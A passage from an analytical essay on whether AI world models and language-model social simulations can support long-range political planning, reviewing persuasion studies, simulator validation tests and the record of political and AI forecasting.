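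These results can't establish that AI persuasion will always be weak in practice, because the study covered one issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction. A company willing to argue openly could have a larger effect. The results are useful for a world model because they show which quantities a short trial leaves out. To predict a campaign, the model needs estimates of how many people the message will reach, how strongly it will affect them in that setting, how long the effect will last and how opponents will respond. The open conversation measured only the strength of the effect, and in an unusually favourable setting.

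### Discoveries that the record lacks

AI persuaders also illustrate a gap that more historical data could not have filled. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and AI moved them nearly twice as much. A model trained on political campaigns up to 2020 would have learned from human canvassers, because the record up to then contains nothing like the AI.

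The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on such cases in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper argued that the course of history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know, since anyone who could state a future discovery in full today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. He held that this also applied to calculating machines, because no predictor can work out its own future results before it gets to them.

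The premise about discoveries is strongest for their exact content. People can often predict the rough effect of an invention without being able to describe it. Between 2009 and 2019, the price of electricity from new solar farms fell by almost 90%. No one in 2009 could have listed the improvements responsible, but the price of solar panels had fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total capacity since the 1970s. A coalition that extended this trend would have expected a climate treaty to become much cheaper for its members.

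Trends like this exist only for technologies that are already in use. Nothing in the data of 1937 pointed to nuclear weapons, because chemists and physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938. Within eight years, fission had changed the relations between all the great powers. A change like that can happen within the span of a ten-year plan, though most ten-year periods have seen nothing so drastic, and new technologies usually take decades to spread.

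Popper thought his argument still allowed predictions about what will follow if certain conditions hold, and a planner can use those. For example, the coalition can work out what its loans would achieve if energy technology follows its current trend, and what they would achieve if a cheap new source of power made coal worthless, without knowing which will happen.

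## Simulated societies tested against real ones

The treaty coalition needs a way to simulate a future with cheap power so it can work out what its loans would achieve. A social simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people or institutions interact to produce collective outcomes. It can serve as a world model if a planner can enter an action and see the predicted results. Researchers have built such simulations since the late 1950s and have checked some of them against what real people did.

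### Earlier simulators

The Simulmatics Corporation, an American company founded in 1959, used about 100,000 old poll interviews to sort voters into 480 types by region, religion, party and similar traits. Its researchers, including the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, worked for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign in 1960. To simulate an election dominated by Kennedy's Catholicism, they wrote rules by hand for which types would change sides. Across the northern states, the simulated results had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones, even though all the polls dated from 1958 or earlier. This was a good conditional prediction of the kind a planner needs, but it covered only one issue in one election a few months away.

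World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, used equations to link population, food, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared four of its scenarios with decades of data. Of the two that fitted best, one leads to a collapse this century and the other to a milder decline. The scenarios had barely separated by the time the data ended, so nearly fifty years of reasonable agreement couldn't show which outcome was more likely. A treaty model could have the same problem if its rival versions all fit the past and differ only in what they predict after a large country leaves.

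In its Ground Truth programme, the American defence research agency DARPA paid for four artificial societies whose designers knew the rules, then asked teams of social scientists to discover those rules, predict what would happen and recommend policies. Members of one team reported in *Does big data serve policy? Not without context* that familiar variable names had misled them, because they expected the variables to behave as they do in real life. Most methods failed when used alone, but several competing approaches together could give sound predictions even when the rules were imperfectly understood. This is encouraging for planners, though a real society is likely to be harder to work out than an artificial one.

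### How a language-model simulation runs

Hand-written rules limit a simulator to behaviour that its designers thought of. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead asked a language model to decide what each simulated person does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a simulator of this kind, which works as follows:

1. The researchers create personas, which are short descriptions of people with an age, an income, political views and so on, in proportions that match a census or survey.
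2. At each step, the program gives every persona its own view of the world, made up of public news, local notices and messages from its contacts.
3. A language model receives the persona, this view and a memory of the persona's recent actions (the last eight, unless the researchers change the setting). It returns an action, such as moving house or posting a message, and a reason.
4. The program applies everyone's actions together, which changes what people see at the next step.
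5. It adds the actions up into totals, such as the share of people who moved.

In symbols, person $i$ with persona $p_i$, view $e_{i,t}$ and memory $m_{i,t}$ takes the action

$$b_{i,t} = f(p_i, e_{i,t}, m_{i,t}),$$

and the environment $E_t$ then becomes $E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t)$, where $B_t$ is the list of everyone's actions. To test a policy, the researchers copy a run up to a chosen step, add the policy to one copy and let both continue. The gap between the two copies is the simulated effect of the policy.

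The totals often need calibration, a correction fitted to past data. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under COVID-19 rules. They used a straight line, $\hat y = \alpha \bar p + \beta$, to convert the average simulated probability $\bar p$ of an activity into a prediction $\hat y$ of measured movement. Without this step, the error was three times as large. Calibration can remove an exaggeration that is always the same size, but a new policy may produce a different one.

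### The case for simulated people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the best-known defence of the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They list five problems: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by a nonhuman process, and poor performance in new situations. They think researchers can make progress on all five. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a wrong answer does little harm because the main study will still use human participants. A coalition could similarly use a simulation to choose which ten of 200 possible offers to discuss with actual diplomats.

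Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, propose something much more ambitious, a single general world model that can simulate physical events, emotions, social situations, strategy among rivals and "what if" histories. They argue that a world model should be a sandbox for thought experiments, and that most current systems put too much weight on producing good-looking video. Their design would learn from every kind of data, including text. It would represent the world in both discrete symbols and continuous numbers, at several levels of detail, with a language model as part of its core. An agent could practise inside it. They expect knowledge to carry over between domains. For example, a mountaineer's sense of how terrain hides people could help in planning an ambush.

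Tests of the models built on this proposal have so far been physical. *PAN* (2025) sets out three abilities to measure, each dependent on the one before: simulating the result of an action, staying coherent over many steps, and helping an agent choose better. A political simulator would need all three. *PAN 2* (2026), released in November, passed 84.5% of the checks in a test of physical intelligence, while rival models passed between 61.3% and 87.2%. That is a respectable result for physical scenes, but it provides no evidence of how well the model would simulate a parliament.

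### Matching a survey

The strongest survey result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer other questions in that person's role. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the simulations did 85% as well as people repeating themselves. Simulations given only a person's demographic details, without the interview, did 71% as well.

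A larger test gave less impressive results. A team led from Columbia University built digital twins, or simulations of particular individuals, from people's answers to about 500 questions. They compared the twins with the originals in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations given only demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2, though this was higher than with demographic details alone. The twins did worse on political questions than on questions about personality and social life. The results may be weaker than Park's partly because many of the 19 studies used new material, whereas Park's interviews and the General Social Survey cover similar topics.

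A twin can have high accuracy and low correlation. If 75% of people favour a policy, a twin that always answers yes is right 75% of the time but can't identify a single opponent. That would be good enough for a poll but useless to a coalition deciding which members of parliament to call.

Simulated people also tend to vary too little. In most of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. Suppose a treaty needs 60% support in a referendum and is expected to get 55%. If real results typically vary by 10 points around that figure, the treaty has about a 31% chance of passing. A simulation with the right average but a typical variation of only 4 points would put the chance at about 11%, which might lead the coalition to abandon a worthwhile campaign.

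### Matching an experiment

Experiments are a more useful test for a planner because they measure how people respond to an action. In 2024 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and more than 100,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate participants in each condition and averaged its answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so memorization alone can't explain the accuracy.

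This is impressive evidence that a language model can predict the effects of interventions to some degree, but two limits matter for strategy. The simulated effects were generally too large, and accuracy was much lower in a second collection of very large studies, each comparing many treatments with the same aim. The coalition's problem resembles the second collection, because all its offers are meant to win votes and it has to find the best one. If every simulated effect were too large by the same factor, the offers would still be ranked correctly, but the coalition would offer too much for each vote.

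Most of the 476 effects also concerned the answers people gave shortly after reading something. A simulation could match the results of such an experiment perfectly and still mispredict a campaign. In the persuasion study by Velez and colleagues, even the real result of one open conversation poorly predicted the effect of eight weeks of covert messages.

The Emirates study by Koaik and colleagues compared simulated responses to policy with real behaviour. Across six kinds of movement, such as trips to shops and time at home, the simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than a standard statistical method's. But the simulation was worse on three of the six, and its overall advantage came from workplaces, where the statistical method failed badly. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error would have been about 18% higher than the statistical method's. The test used only ten personas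 and ten dates, so it is weak evidence for or against the simulation.

### SocioVerse2 and the official record

SocioVerse2, the simulator from September 2026 whose steps appear above, has had a much broader test. Zhang and colleagues report seven case studies:

| Case | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten textbook simulations | Hand-written rules | Agreement of 0.89 to 0.90, against 0.91 between repeated runs of the rules |
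| Opinion in three US social movements | Attitudes in real tweets over a week | Best correlations of 0.61 to 0.76, against 0.45 to 0.73 for rules alone |
| Segregation in Chicago | 2010 census | Recovered about half of a disturbance to the Black–White pattern |
| Chinese drug procurement | Firms that won contracts | F1 score of 0.790, against 0.784 for a simpler simulation |
| Consumer confidence | Official indices | Average error of 3.45 points in the US |
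| US manufacturing index | First published figures | Average error of 0.892 points, against 0.894 for "no change" |
| German car sales by brand | Registrations | Average error of 0.44 percentage points after calibration to the same registrations |

The Chicago simulation used 19,235 simulated households in 781 neighbourhoods over 15 steps. It needed about 275,000 calls to a language model, even though one call often decided for a whole group of similar households. Zhang and colleagues started from the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random, and tested whether the simulated city would return to its real pattern. They used the dissimilarity index, which is the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly. For Black and White residents, the random moves lowered the index from 0.835 to 0.716, and the simulation then raised it to 0.782.

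Segregation moved in the right direction, and for a plausible reason, since it fell further instead of recovering when the prompts left out race. Still, a simple rule in which households move to the best available neighbourhood reached 0.788 on the same measure, though the language model did better on the three main pairs of groups taken together. The final map explained 79% of the variation between neighbourhoods in the real one, but 85% of households had started in the right place. Limits on how many households could move also kept the simulation from overshooting. The target was the city's own starting pattern and the steps have no fixed length in years, so this wasn't a forecast, as starting in 2010 and predicting the 2020 census would have been.

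The manufacturing study is a cleaner test because it includes 32 months after the language model's stated knowledge cutoff. Three hundred simulated firms answered the monthly questions that real purchasing managers answer, and the program combined their replies into an index. It beat a forecast of "no change" by 0.002 points. It predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a proxy for market consensus. Those percentages fit 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, so the lead may be only two months.

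In the consumer confidence study, the simulation beat 12 statistical methods in the United States, the European Union and Japan, and did especially well around shocks such as the outbreak of war in Ukraine. But the 12 methods didn't include a simple "no change" forecast, and the simulation blended its own estimate with the previous month's official figure. In the three months after the model's cutoff, its average error was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best competing method, but three months are too few to support a firm conclusion.

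Both index studies also gave the simulator fresh real data every month, so they tested its one-step error, whereas a ten-year rollout has to continue from its own predictions. The tweet study covered 14 steps of 12 hours each, with real news added during the run. None of these comparisons shows how the simulator would perform after two or three years without new real data.

The copied runs used to test policies have no real counterpart. Zhang and colleagues state that differences between these runs are contrasts inside the simulation, and that claims about real effects need outside evidence. The same applies to the gains that the procurement study reports for government, firms and hospitals, because the real record could confirm only which firms won.

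### PoliticalSim's elections and parliaments

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, November 2026) simulates elections and then follows bills through committees, budget talks, lobbying and a final vote. The team simulated national elections in seven democracies, including Japan, Germany and the United States, and ran each one with four language models. The simulated voters had incomes, religions, local concerns and party habits, and were given the results of the previous election. The program hid the parties' names and gave each party a position on two real issues.

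The simulation correctly predicted which party would win the most seats in only 4 of 28 runs. In the United States, where there were only two possible parties, all four models predicted the wrong one. The runs share voters and platforms, so this is closer to one failure than to four. The best model ranked the parties fairly well in four of the seven countries, with correlations above 0.6, but Onami and colleagues had given it the previous vote shares. They did not report how accurate a forecast that repeated the last result would have been.

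Some summary measures were nearly exact even in elections that the simulation got wrong. One such measure is how far parties' shares of seats differ from their shares of votes. For Japan, one model produced 16.3, close to the real figure of 16.28, but it named the wrong winner and its ranking of parties had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real one.

The parliamentary stage used 100 fictional bills, so there are no real votes to compare it with. Onami and colleagues instead checked it against political theory, for example by testing whether officials ask for larger budgets than a committee would prefer. They also removed one mechanism at a time. Removing party discipline reversed the outcome of 29% of bills, the largest effect of any mechanism. But the direction of the effect depended on the language model used, since discipline raised the share of bills enacted by 20 percentage points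 with one model and lowered it by 12 with another. A coalition deciding whether to lobby party leaders or individual members would therefore get opposite advice depending on the model.

All four models were small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what a frontier model could do with the same design. They do show that realistic institutions and plausible voters aren't enough on their own.

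### Right averages from the wrong mechanism

A simulation can match a survey's averages and still get the relationships behind them wrong. In a 2024 study, the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play American survey respondents and rate social groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey. But when the researchers estimated how traits such as party and age relate to the ratings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A campaign that targeted voters using these estimates would often have approached the wrong people.

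Scores can also be high because there was little to predict. In SocioVerse2's tweet study, simulated users matched the real person's stance on the MeToo movement 97% of the time, but nearly everyone in the sample had the same stance, and the F1 score was only 0.34. If that score gives the three possible stances equal weight, a program that assigned everyone the majority stance would have scored 0.33.

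Small changes in wording can affect results more than the social process that researchers want to study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same personality in prose, in bullet points or as a table. For GPT-5.2, the format alone changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another leading model's rate by one point, so researchers can't assume either result is typical.

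*Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) found that the number of people in a simulation can determine whether a social mechanism works. In a simple rule-based society, anyone treated badly told four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which someone had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and fear of a bad reputation almost stopped affecting behaviour. Replacing gossip with a public record restored the effect. A treaty simulation tested with eight governments might therefore give the wrong answer for 100, depending on whether governments hear about broken promises privately or publicly.

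Wu and Xiao also found that language models can respond differently to the same facts depending on whether they are given as a count or a percentage. In one game, the share of players who gave money without any information about their partner rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed. A coalition that reran last month's simulation could get a different answer even if nothing in the world had changed.

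Conversation between simulated people is another doubtful mechanism. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) studied agents that played companies and governments. The agents adopted a given action 5.8% of the time without a proposal from a partner, 35.5% after a full persuasive pitch, and 40.5% when the action was simply listed as an option. They had responded to seeing the option, and the arguments added nothing measurable. In another scenario, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

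Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many simulations concentrate on talk and neglect the rules, incentives and information that shape real choices. For instance, if a law works by changing the chance of an audit, a simulation in which agents only discuss the law can't show its effect. PoliticalSim partly addresses this by modeling electoral rules in detail, but its election results suggest that this doesn't make up for unrealistic voters.

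Leakage makes all such tests harder to interpret. A language model asked to simulate the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union was trained on text about the result. Hiding names and dates helps only if the remaining details don't identify the event. SocioVerse2 limits the data at each step to what was public at the time, but this doesn't erase what the language model learned in training. Only tests on events after that training, or on results still unpublished at the time, rule out leakage. On those tests, SocioVerse2's lead over simple methods was small or rested on a few months.

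### What defenders reply

Defenders can point out that simulations should be compared with the alternatives. GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments at least as well as people did, and most policies are never tested in an experiment. Forrester made a similar point about mental models. This is a good argument for consulting a simulation, but a weaker one for letting it choose a ten-year plan. Diplomats can notice when their own assumptions stop working, while a planner may search for exactly the plans that its simulator gets wrong.

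They can also reply that better information and training reduce the faults. Two-hour interviews improved the simulated Americans, and Le and colleagues found that a small model trained on past policies was better than much larger models without that training at judging who would gain or lose from a new policy. Systems have also improved greatly since GPT-4. But greater ability doesn't always remove the faults, because GPT-5.2 was the model with the 76-point swing.

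Changing the wording does not always change the conclusion. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, a report that a partner had behaved badly lowered giving under five different wordings and with five of the six models tested, though the size of the drop varied. A planner that only needs to rank two options can use a result whose direction is consistent. To test for that consistency, Ye and colleagues recommend varying the prompts, the memory and the network of contacts, and claiming only what holds across those changes.

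Another remedy is to combine simulated people with real ones. Suppose researchers survey 100 people, simulate the same 100 and then simulate thousands more. The comparison on the first 100 lets them correct the average error of the rest. If the correlation between people and their simulations is $r$, the best such combination is as precise as a survey of

$$\frac{100}{1-r^2}$$

people. With $r = 0.7$, the 100 interviews are worth 196. With the 0.2 that the Columbia team found, they are worth only 104. The method is safe even when the simulation is bad, but it requires real people to answer the question, and no one can interview the legislators of 2035.

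### Predicting a political sequence

To reproduce a survey, a simulator has to predict answers at one moment, and to reproduce an experiment, it has to predict the difference between two groups. To support political strategy, it has to predict a chain of events in which each event changes the conditions for the next. For example, a government might fall, its successor might reopen the budget, and a treaty vote might then move to the following spring. A simulator that reproduces surveys and experiments very well could still get the timing of an election wrong, and its later answers would then describe the wrong parliament.

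Le and colleagues tested one step in such a chain, whether a bill on AI policy would become law. On 99 bills with known outcomes, a language model given only the bill's text scored 0.80 for balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on adopted and failed bills. A rule based only on whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86, because so few federal bills pass. Adding dated events from before the decision raised the model's score to 0.89. A version that combined several agents reached 0.96, but 64% of the bills had been decided before its models were trained, so the training data may have included their outcomes.

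In a related task, three language models predicted who would gain or lose from 153 policies. All three did better when one prompt asked about every party at once than when each party had its own agent. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own barely helped, and up to 20 rounds of discussion gave no consistent improvement. The coalition might therefore get better predictions by asking a language model directly than by simulating a summit, at least for questions with short answers. A simulation could still be worth running if the coalition wanted to explore how events might unfold.

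No simulation described here has predicted a dated sequence of political events over several years, partly because such a test is hard to set up. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with simulated people, which found that the only test in 15 of them was whether the behaviour seemed plausible. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that ordinary accuracy scores can't validate a policy simulation, because policies nobody adopted have no outcomes. If the coalition simulates a loan and a tariff and then offers the loan, it can check only its prediction about the loan.

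Researchers could still test a simulator by training a language model only on text from before 2016, simulating the next ten years many times, and comparing how often events occurred in the simulations with what actually happened. The model would have less training data than current ones, but that data wouldn't include the outcomes. Researchers could also use a simulator to predict the results of natural experiments, such as India's reserved village councils, before giving it any data on them. Each experiment would test one prediction about the effect of an intervention.

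The number of calls each run needs would limit how many such tests could be run and how many plans a coalition could compare. At the Chicago study's 275,000 calls per run, simulating 20 treaty plans 100 times each would take 550 million calls. Each run would cover 15 steps, but the coalition's plan has 40.

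## How far ahead political events have been forecast

Researchers have been scoring political forecasts for about forty years, so the record covers longer horizons than any test of a simulator. Philip Tetlock, who later identified the superforecasters, built the first large collection. Beginning in the 1980s, he gathered about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, mostly about events within one, three or five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists struggled to beat educated people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a baseline that extended the historical rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell for events further ahead, but how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

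In the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts' forecasts had declined towards chance at five years ahead. They knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast anything beyond the obvious about politics ten years ahead.

The Good Judgment Project measured shorter horizons in finer detail. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led it from 2011 to 2015, as part of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, nearly all of which resolved within a year. They could revise their answers at any time, so the researchers could track how accuracy changed as the event approached. Everyone was less accurate further from the event, but superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary volunteers were at 100. However, 300 days is only about three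 of the treaty coalition's 40 quarters. Nobody knows whether this roughly threefold advantage would hold over longer periods, so that superforecasters could forecast nine years ahead as well as ordinary volunteers forecast three.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from a side project that Tetlock could not finish scoring until 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list. They also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Sudan would break away or the border between Russia and Ukraine would move.

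Four of the 13 had worked on nuclear weapons or proliferation, as had 11 of the 34. Nine of the 34 were experts on borders and secession. Tetlock and colleagues report these scores, averaged over the three horizons. The last two columns come from their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

| Group | Brier score | Score from giving every question the average rate | Ranking accuracy at 5 years | Ranking accuracy at 25 years |
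|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that the forecasts gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The average rate is a hard baseline to beat, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how often these events would happen.

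Error grew by about 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 a year for borders. At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was about 0.05, roughly half the 0.105 for a baseline forecast that gave every country the actual 25-year rate. The border forecasters had lost most of their advantage by then, with an error of about 0.15 against 0.174 for the same kind of baseline.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. To build a bomb, a country needs an active weapons programme, a serious threat, and leaders whom neither alliances nor sanctions will dissuade, and experts can check for these conditions. Borders change for many reasons that have little in common. Treisman also says that the effect of economic development on whether countries become democratic is easier to forecast over the long range than the short.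 Error therefore doesn't have to rise with the horizon on every question.

Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success depends largely on those cases. The experts gave each of them a 71–75% chance over 25 years, while the others gave 51–54%. But the experts also gave a 52% chance to Iran, which did not declare itself a nuclear power in that time. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had done so, the experts' lead grew slightly. When they imagined weapons spreading to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as well, the lead in Brier score shrank from about 0.03 to 0.02.

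Such a record can depend heavily on one event. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others at 18%. The experts scored better because no nuclear weapons were used. Their use would have reversed the ranking, and we can't tell from one outcome whether the experts judged the risk well or the world was lucky.

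Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving outcomes to give forecasters a fair chance. The results refute the claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible, but they don't show how far ahead political events can typically be forecast.

One common mistake at long horizons is arithmetical. If a border has a 10% chance of changing within five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is

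$$1 - (1-0.1)^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Most people who put the risk at 10% or more for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies, although the proliferation experts came closest to it. A computer model would apply the formula correctly, but its users would still need the right five-year risk and some reason to think the risk will stay the same.

### Wars and recessions

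In 2010, a team led by the political scientist Jack Goldstone reported that a model with only a few variables, including the type of government and infant mortality, could identify countries heading for civil war or a similar crisis two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. This accuracy is less useful than it sounds because such crises are rare. If 2% of countries enter one in a given year, and the model is right about 80% of them and 80% of the rest, only about one warning in 13 will be followed by a crisis.

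Håvard Hegre and colleagues forecast further ahead in 2013. They fitted a model to data from 1970 to 2000 and tested it on 2007 to 2009. Seven to nine years ahead, it identified 79% of the cases of internal armed conflict and raised a false alarm in 8.5% of the cases without conflict. This task is easier because a country at war in 2000 was much more likely than others to be at war in 2008. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting an outbreak of violence in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting.

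Hegre's team also forecast that the share of countries with internal conflicts would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% by 2050. So far, conflict has increased instead. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since 1946, spread over 36 countries. A model can evidently rank countries well and still get the world total wrong, presumably because something it left out affected many countries together. Such a model would help the treaty coalition decide which governments to court first, but would be a poor guide to whether 60 of them will ever ratify.

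The economists Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel (2021) measured the predictability horizon more directly, by testing how far ahead professional forecasts still beat a baseline that always predicts the variable's average. They found that forecasts of the main economic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. This result fits the curve in Barak and Edelman's essay, which gave no figure for the horizon.

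Forecasts are less accurate at turning points. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani (2018) studied recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. By April of the year before each recession, the average forecast had predicted only five of the 153.

The result for growth rates doesn't apply to every economic quantity. John Galbraith and Greg Tkacz (2007) found that forecasts of some quantities had useful content several years ahead, while others had almost none after a month or two. Levels can also be forecast further ahead than rates of change. Nobody can say how fast Germany's economy will grow in 2034, but it will almost certainly be larger than Kenya's. A planner can therefore forecast which governments can afford to lend much further ahead than the date of the next recession.

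### AI forecasters catch up

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench combines dataset questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and counts of political violence, with market questions, which the institute takes from prediction platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement.

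These systems combine a language model with other software. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, finds and filters recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before giving a final probability.

The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. This estimate becomes less reliable over time, which weakens the comparison. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn of 2026. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap.

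Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have even drawn level with superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main criticism is reasonable. An AI system that starts from market prices will move whenever the market moves, including when traders overreact to news. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined how much the price matters on ForecastBench, which shows forecasters the current market price and had tested 527 forecasters by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none clearly did better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Someone who copied the price would have outranked almost everyone, so a tie on these questions may reflect the market's skill more than either side's.

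AI forecasts seem to contain some information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions. Averaging the system's forecasts with the market's still beat the market alone, which could not happen if the system had merely copied the market price with added noise.

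A cleaner comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which pits a team of its ten best-placed bots against ten professional human forecasters and hides the humans' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between the teams is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{humans}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, gives the average for every season so far:

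| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 20 points means that when the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 50% and 50.1%. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), and the data are consistent with a true lead of about six points for either side.

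Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins.

AI has improved in open competition too. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the summer of 2025, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551. That rank overstates its skill, because most entrants skip many questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bot was also 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of them. Specialized systems have since done far better, and one came third in the spring of 2026, behind two people. AI systems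 took the top two places in the next cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, so these rankings are weaker evidence than the team results.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind that these results brought about. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August he thought they were close, though he also works with one of the firms that make such systems.

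Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans has held so far, because the bots have only tied with the professionals. They would also expect a tie if people were already near the limit of possible accuracy. But the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, and two close seasons can't show whether they have stopped improving or are about to overtake the professionals. Future seasons could settle this, since a true lead of ten points, half the professionals' lead in mid-2025, would probably be visible in a single season of about 100 questions. The test would be imperfect because the Metaculus questions also cover business, technology and sport, while the prediction is about geopolitics.

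### The dispute over headroom

If people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, better AI will add little even on short-range questions. The researcher Daniel Reeves argues that this limit is low, citing a study he and colleagues published in 2010. The study compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports matches and film revenues. The markets had only 3% to 6% less error, although traders could use far more information than the models. This suggests that most of the remaining error was due to chance.

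The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the percentages look small partly because of what the study measured. In the sports data, a model that used both teams' records beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market beat the better model by another 0.4 points, half the gain from adding the teams' records. Sports leagues also work hard to keep results uncertain, for example by capping team spending on players. On Metaculus questions, professionals beat a simple baseline by about 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets.

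Reeves and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They repeated their analysis for matches between strong and weak teams, which should be easier to predict, and again found that markets had only a small advantage. Alexander isn't convinced, because people have already removed much more uncertainty from geopolitics than from sport. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%.

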